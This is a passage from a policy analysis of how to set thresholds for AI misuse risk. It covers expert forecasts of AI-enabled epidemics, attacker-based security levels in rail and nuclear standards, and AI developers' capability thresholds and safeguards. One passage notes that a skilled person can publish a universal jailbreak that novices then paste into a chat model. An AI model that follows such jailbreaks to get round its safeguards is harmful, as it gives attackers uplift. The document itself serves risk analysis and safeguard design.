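The most relevant forecasts for misuse come from a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then under various assumptions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

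| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

According to the last two rows, the safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds. That is a risk reduction factor of 9.5, just below the SIL 1 range. This factor is based on medians, so it may not match any single expert's view.

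Some of the panel's other answers can be checked against later events. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, which met the condition for the 1.5% estimate.

A later panel adjusted for this less than the first panel's answers would suggest. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3's result. The median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The two panels may have differed in other ways, but experts seem to be poor at predicting how news will change their beliefs.

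The second panel also predicted the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, and most of the forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. Virologists gave the highest median forecasts, at 30% success without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The groups were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

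Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The panels had expected AI's test scores to improve more slowly than they did, and had overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out in their risk estimates.

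### How far apart the answers are

The median doesn't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the second panel, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter put it at 1% or higher, a factor of 200. We can't use accuracy on the trial to decide which forecasters to believe, because the 15 most accurate disagreed nearly as widely, with a median of 0.18%.

The participants' answers were noticeably closer together in the second survey. By then they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so part of the agreement may come from people moving towards the group.

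The estimates also depend on who gives them. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally gave lower risks of biological catastrophe than biosecurity experts did. The gap was smallest for natural diseases (1% against 0.85%), where both groups had a long history to consult. SaferAI's cybersecurity experts similarly disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers.

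The wording of the question can matter just as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over five years. They gave 18 of them, including weapons and cyberattacks, more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Ordinary cybercrime may already cost $500 billion a year, so an expert who counted accumulated losses could give a high answer without expecting any single disaster.

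The epidemic forecasts have a similar problem because Parry and colleagues count accidental releases from laboratories as well as deliberate ones. Even if their 0.3% figure were accurate, it would not be the probability of deliberate misuse alone.

### Intervals and sets of probabilities

An analyst who has a view but can't defend a single number can give a range. After a technician at a Siberian laboratory died of plague in autumn 2026, the forecasting team Sentinel put the chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next year at 0.7%, with a range of 0.1% to 2.0% (quoted in Alexander, 2026, *Top Forecasters On The Plague*).

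The theory of imprecise probability treats a range such as 0.1% to 2% as a set of probabilities, all consistent with the evidence. Someone with that range would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and would sell the ticket for $2 or more. They would not trade at prices in between.

Interval width puts the two sides of the argument on one scale. A single probability is an interval of zero width, while Kent's unqualified "possible" corresponds to the interval from 0 to 100%. Analysts can choose a width that reflects how much they know.

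Take the second panel's middle range of 0.005% to 1% a year, with its median of 0.3%. Suppose that an outbreak would cost $1 trillion and that a government is considering several measures, each of which would halve the risk. A measure is worth buying if

cost < probability × 0.5 × $1 trillion.

| Yearly cost | Worth buying above | At 0.005% | At 0.3% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.002% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
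| $500 million | 0.1% | No | Yes | Yes |
| $3 billion | 0.6% | No | No | Yes |
| $10 billion | 2% | No | No | No |

The first and last decisions are the same across the whole interval, so officials who disagree by a factor of 200 about the risk can still agree to buy the $10 million measure and reject the $10 billion one. Further research into attackers' intentions would be useful for either choice only if it could move the estimate outside the interval.

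The interval alone isn't enough to decide whether to buy the other two measures. A government that plans for the highest probability would buy both, while one that uses the median would buy only the $500 million measure. To decide on the $3 billion measure, a government would only need to know whether the risk is above or below 0.6%.

As with the rebuilt risk graph, the median can also understate expected harm, which depends on the mean. If the highest quarter of the panel's answers averaged 2.1%, the mean of all the answers would be at least 0.6%, enough to justify the $3 billion measure. This could happen without changing the median or either end of the interval. Anyone using a panel's forecasts to set a budget therefore needs to see the highest answers and decide how much to trust the people who gave them.

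Intervals help with Braband's approval problem when the decision is the same at both ends, because an authority can then approve a design without choosing between two experts' numbers. Otherwise, people will argue about where the interval should end. A company that wanted to avoid the $3 billion measure could submit an interval that stopped at 0.5%. The authority could prevent this by setting the interval itself before any company applied, although it would still have to defend the upper limit. It would also need a separate interval for each proposed design if attackers were likely to react to the design.

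## Setting requirements without an attack probability

An authority can describe the kind of person or group that a system must withstand and ask every supplier to show that such an attacker would fail. It then doesn't have to choose between two suppliers' probabilities, though someone still has to decide how much protection is enough. AI companies similarly set the capabilities a model must have before stronger safeguards apply, and legislators set how much damage counts as catastrophic.

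### Security levels that describe an attacker

Braband sets out how the four security levels of IEC 62443, the standards for industrial control systems, define the attacker:

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or unintended violation | | | |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
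| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

Engineers group the parts of a system that need the same protection into zones and set a target level of protection for each zone. They compare the target with the level the design can support, and later with the level the finished system reaches. If either falls short, they add other measures, such as locks or stricter procedures.

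A zone is sufficiently protected when it meets a published list of requirements for its level. Level 1 has 41 requirements. Railway safety standards already cover more than half of them directly, partly because operator errors and foreseeable misuse are safety problems too. IEC 61508 treats design errors in a similar way, by setting requirements for each level.

A full rating consists of seven levels, one for each group of requirements, such as control of who uses the system, confidentiality and availability. Each level runs from 0 to 4, so there are 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations. Braband reduces these to four for railway signalling by keeping confidentiality and availability at level 1, because they have little effect on safety, and giving the other five groups the same level.

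### Choosing the attacker for a railway

DKE 0831-104, a German standard for railway signalling from 2015, sets out how to choose the level. Engineers first decide whether they have to assume deliberate attacks on a zone at all. If not, the zone gets level 1. Otherwise, they rate the resources and know-how of a realistic attacker and read off a preliminary level:

| | Low resources | Medium resources | Extended resources |
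|---|---|---|---|
| Common know-how | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| System-specific know-how | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Extended know-how | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The table isn't symmetrical, because an attacker with plenty of money can buy skill. If several kinds of attacker are realistic, the highest level applies.

Engineers then subtract one level if the attacker would have to come to the site, if investigators could trace and identify the attacker, or if the attack would have little or no effect on safety. They subtract only one level even if all three are true. Suppose a group has medium resources and system-specific know-how, which gives a preliminary level of 3. The zone needs level 2 if the group has to open a cabinet beside the track, but still needs level 3 if the group can cause a collision from another country without leaving evidence.

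An attack-potential score measures what an attack would require, while the German method, Braband stresses, rates the attacker whom the railway realistically faces. The two methods therefore respond differently to AI. Under the German method, if a model gives system-specific know-how to people with low resources and common know-how, their preliminary level rises from 2 to 3. The level for attackers with extended resources stays at 4 because they could already hire the experts. These levels do not depend on how many people the model helps.

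The railway operator and the safety authority together choose the attacker that suppliers must design against. This solves the problem of suppliers submitting different probabilities, because both must build for the same attacker and neither gains by assuming that attacks will be rare.

Braband acknowledges the criticism that this method concentrates too much on attackers' capability and may miss some scenarios. He suggests checking the result with an ordinary risk matrix, which uses the likelihood estimates the method was meant to avoid. If a threat to safety still comes out as intolerable, the engineers may have picked the wrong level.

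The classes are based on the assumption that skill stays with the person who has it. This would be another difficulty for an AI developer that copied the method, because a highly skilled person can publish a universal jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chat window. The developer would have to base the level on the most skilled attacker likely to share a jailbreak, even if the people it worries about are novices.

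### The design basis threat in nuclear security

States have long set nuclear security requirements by drawing up a design basis threat, which describes the people who might try to steal nuclear material or sabotage a site. The description can cover their numbers, weapons, tools and training, and whether an employee helps them. The operator must design its protection to defeat the adversary described, and the state is responsible for protecting against stronger ones.

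Suppose the barriers at a site would hold the specified attackers for 12 minutes after an alarm, and enough guards can arrive in 8. The site passes with 4 minutes to spare, and an exercise can test both figures. Nobody has to estimate how likely such an attack is. If the state adds a cutting tool to the attackers' specified equipment that gets them through in 7 minutes, the site fails, even though the chance of an attack may not have changed.

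The *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, suggests a similar approach for computer attacks on trains and signals. Engineers might design a system to withstand attackers up to a stated capability and estimate the risk from those attackers numerically. They might then assume that they can't prevent more sophisticated attacks, and rely on resilience and incident management for those. The code borrows a scale with seven grades of attacker sophistication, from people who run tools they don't understand to states that tamper with products during manufacture.

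NPSA advises engineers to update their risk estimates after events such as the release of a tool that lets less capable attackers do what only more capable ones could before. Suppose three groups of attackers, from least to most capable, make ten, one and 0.1 attempts a year on a system that can withstand all but the most capable group. The system then faces 0.1 attempts a year that it cannot withstand. If a new AI model makes the middle group as capable as the top one, that number rises 11-fold to 1.1, even though the system and the number of people who want to attack it have not changed.

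Some AI models may already have this effect. On NPSA's scale, attackers in the middle grades use only known flaws, and only those graded "expert" or higher can attack unknown ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that its Astra model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. A middle-grade attacker with unrestricted use of Astra could therefore attack like someone at least one grade higher.

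### Which AI thresholds mention harm

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies committed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Most chose capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues cite a review of 12 published safety policies, of which nine had such thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development.

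The three leading American companies word theirs quite differently:

| Company and area | What the model can do | Attacker named | Harm named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or find and exploit flaws that matter in practice | None | None |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None | None |
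| Google DeepMind, cyber | Give enough help with high-impact attacks | None | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help in reference scenarios | Low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Basic technical background | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
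| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | Stand in for scarce specialists | Well-resourced team | Potential for harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Only Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) mentions expected harm, which by definition includes a likelihood. It measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI, but puts no number on "severe scale", so an outsider can't calculate whether a model has reached the threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. This might happen if the model could automate attacks but few people were in a position to use it.

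Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 from July, comes closest to an attacker-based standard. Anthropic describes the policy's well-resourced team as having, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top programmes. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks because Anthropic dropped that category in February.

OpenAI uses the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to track capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, but the framework's two cyber thresholds describe only what a model can do, which makes them quick to apply. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how expert assessments and a few days of tests on Astra led the company to conclude that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security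 requirements. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI didn't have to estimate how many people would misuse Astra to make any of these decisions.

The wording may soon change. Constantin reported in August that a new framework was coming (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 18 November, OpenAI published safeguards for three stages: research, internal use and release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, these safeguards include a mechanism to stop a model's output in research runs within 35 seconds of an instruction (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Engineers can test that figure, much as they test a valve's closing time.

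### How much protection a threshold calls for

A capability threshold determines when a company needs stronger safeguards, but not how strong they must be. All three companies set the required strength in words that depend on likelihood.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI aims to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, approves of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

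Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached a misuse threshold only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often people have attempted similar misuse. If past attempts suggest that more are likely, the safeguards have to be stronger. This is similar to how W works in a risk graph, but without a scale. The company admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

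Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set out the protections needed at each level of capability to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. For future models, the current version replaces lists of controls with arguments. For known weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. A reader can't tell whether a 10% increase would count as significant or only a tenfold one.

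Anthropic says the risk reports it now publishes every three to six months quantify risk across its models. Its policy requires only that the reports analyse the risk remaining for each threat and explain the company's reasoning, which they could do without giving any probabilities.

### Using risk estimates to set the threshold

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. According to the paper, AI capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often omit outside factors, such as which attackers are active. This makes it harder for companies to justify any particular strength of safeguard.

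In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a compromise. A company first defines how much risk is tolerable, then uses risk estimates to help set its capability thresholds. When deciding about a particular model, it relies mainly on those thresholds, because risk estimates aren't yet reliable enough to determine whether a model should be released. As the estimates improve, they could have a more direct role.

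The middle case from the rebuilt risk graph shows how this could work. Each actor tries once in 20 years, with a 0.0001 chance of success without AI, and the developer accepts 0.0001 extra successful attacks a year. If N is the number of actors and R is the factor by which a safeguard reduces the added harm, the greatest tolerable uplift is

U = 1 + R × 0.0001 / (N × 0.05 × 0.0001).

| Actors | Greatest uplift with no safeguard | With a safeguard that cuts added harm 100-fold |
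|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 101 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 2,000 | 1.01 | 2 |

A developer that settled on 200 actors would require the safeguard once a model raised the chance of success by more than 10%, and a stronger one once it raised the chance more than 11-fold. The people who test the model would not need to consider the number of actors, because the thresholds already account for it.

The lower threshold would be hard to test. In a laboratory trial where 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, detecting a 10% relative increase with 80% probability would take about 23,000 people in each group. A developer would have to use an indicator that is easier to measure, such as scores on a set of questions, and leave a margin for its error in predicting real success.

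Researchers have taken up the proposal more fully than companies have. Anterola and colleagues follow it in their model of cyber harm, which they present as a way to decide where to set thresholds, not as a rule for releasing models. Ziosi and colleagues list it with several later papers on how to base capability thresholds on risk models. Of the three companies, Google DeepMind uses the wording closest to the proposal. But none of the three gives a tolerable frequency for its thresholds, so they are using the proposal's third step without having published the result of the first.

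### How the law defines severe risk

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both concern catastrophic risk. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws define it as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 applies this definition to a single incident and covers risks that are "foreseeable and material". It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework but lets them choose their own thresholds.

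The European Union defines systemic risk more broadly. The AI Act refers to a model's reach and to its foreseeable effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no minimum for deaths or financial damage. Companies can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

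Only the EU code calls for companies to estimate the probability of harm, and it allows estimates in words. A company may rate a risk as "unlikely" with "high" impact in a matrix without stating a percentage. Sherman Kent's colleagues gave odds from 20% to 80% for a phrase they had all agreed on, so two companies could easily put different risks in the same cell of the matrix. The code also has companies define their risk tiers by capabilities, and they can choose whether to add risk estimates.

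A definition based only on severity can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one model adds a 10% yearly chance of an incident that kills 40 people and injures nobody else, and another adds a one in a million yearly chance of an incident that kills 60. The first adds four expected deaths a year and the second 0.00006, but only the second incident is large enough to meet the American definition. A one in a million risk may well not count as material under that definition, but deciding this requires a judgement of probability, and the definition gives no figure to support one.

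The companies also keep the legal definitions separate from their own. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with SB 53 in separate documents. An incident that cost $2 billion would be catastrophic under SB 53 but fall far short of Anthropic's definition. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks.

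### Where the likelihood went

Arguably, all these methods still depend on an unstated estimate of how likely an attack is. The German railway standard gives a zone level 1 if engineers don't need to assume deliberate attacks, which in practice treats the probability of such attacks as close to zero. It doesn't rate motivation directly, because motivation depends on where the attacker has to be and whether anyone could trace the attack. Subtracting a level for a traceable attack therefore assumes that fear of being caught will deter some people. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the effect justifies subtracting exactly one level.

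A design basis threat involves the same kind of choice. A state that specifies a small armed group and leaves out a larger one has judged the larger one too unlikely, or too expensive to defend against, for every site to have to prepare for it. The state could avoid judging likelihood by specifying the strongest adversary anyone can imagine, but it would then be planning for the worst case, which is also the drawback of robust choice when a defender includes every case.

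A cutoff is in effect an extreme probability estimate, because engineers who design only for attackers up to a certain class act as if those attackers were certain to come and stronger ones never would. With a numerical estimate, they could treat stronger attackers as rare but still worth some protection. NPSA partly deals with this by having organisations prepare to recover from attacks stronger than those they designed for.

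The hidden estimate in a capability threshold can sometimes be worked out. Suppose a company requires no safeguard until a model doubles attackers' chance of success. If it accepts 0.0001 extra successful attacks a year and the other inputs in the table above are right, its threshold makes sense only if there are no more than 20 actors. The company may never have discussed the number of actors, but its decisions to release models have assumed that limit.

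The objection is correct, but the methods still have some use. A site operator can test fences and guards against a stated adversary, and a red team can test a safeguard against a stated budget, but neither can test how often attacks will occur. Measuring the defence separately from the attack rate at least keeps uncertainty about attackers out of that measurement.

### Who makes the judgement

The best reply to the objection is that somebody has to judge likelihood, and it is better for an accountable body to do so once and openly than for each supplier to do it privately. This is largely what happens on the German railways, where the operator and the authority record which attacker they chose, so anyone who disagrees knows whom to contact.

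The reply is weaker for nuclear sites. The state is accountable for the adversary it specifies, but it usually keeps the details secret because they would show an attacker what the guards aren't prepared for. Operators and inspectors can challenge the choice, but the public mostly has to trust it.

It is weaker still for AI. The companies publish their thresholds, but they also write them, apply them to their own models and revise them. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and four more versions by July, three of which changed how it defines a capability threshold. The rapid improvement of models was a good reason to revise, but it means the company makes the judgement again every few months instead of once.

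Accountability is also mostly internal. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the company's case relies heavily on marginal risk. The policy requires outside review only if the trust asks for it, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the company has removed important information from the public report. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, similarly finds that the framework relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

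*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Anthropic itself says in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers, decide which of them must make a case for safety, and judge whether each case is good enough. Koessler and colleagues also concluded that regulators should ultimately define tolerable risk. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but doesn't give anyone else the job of choosing the thresholds.

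Companies could make the judgement more open without waiting for a regulator. NPSA asks railway organisations to identify their assumptions about how common, capable and motivated attackers are, and to work out how those assumptions affect the claim that a risk is tolerable. An AI company could publish the same information beside each threshold. Suppose it wrote that it requires safeguards once a model doubles an attacker's chance of success, because it expects no more than 20 people to try. A biosecurity expert who thought the number was nearer 200 could reply that the threshold should be a 10% increase.
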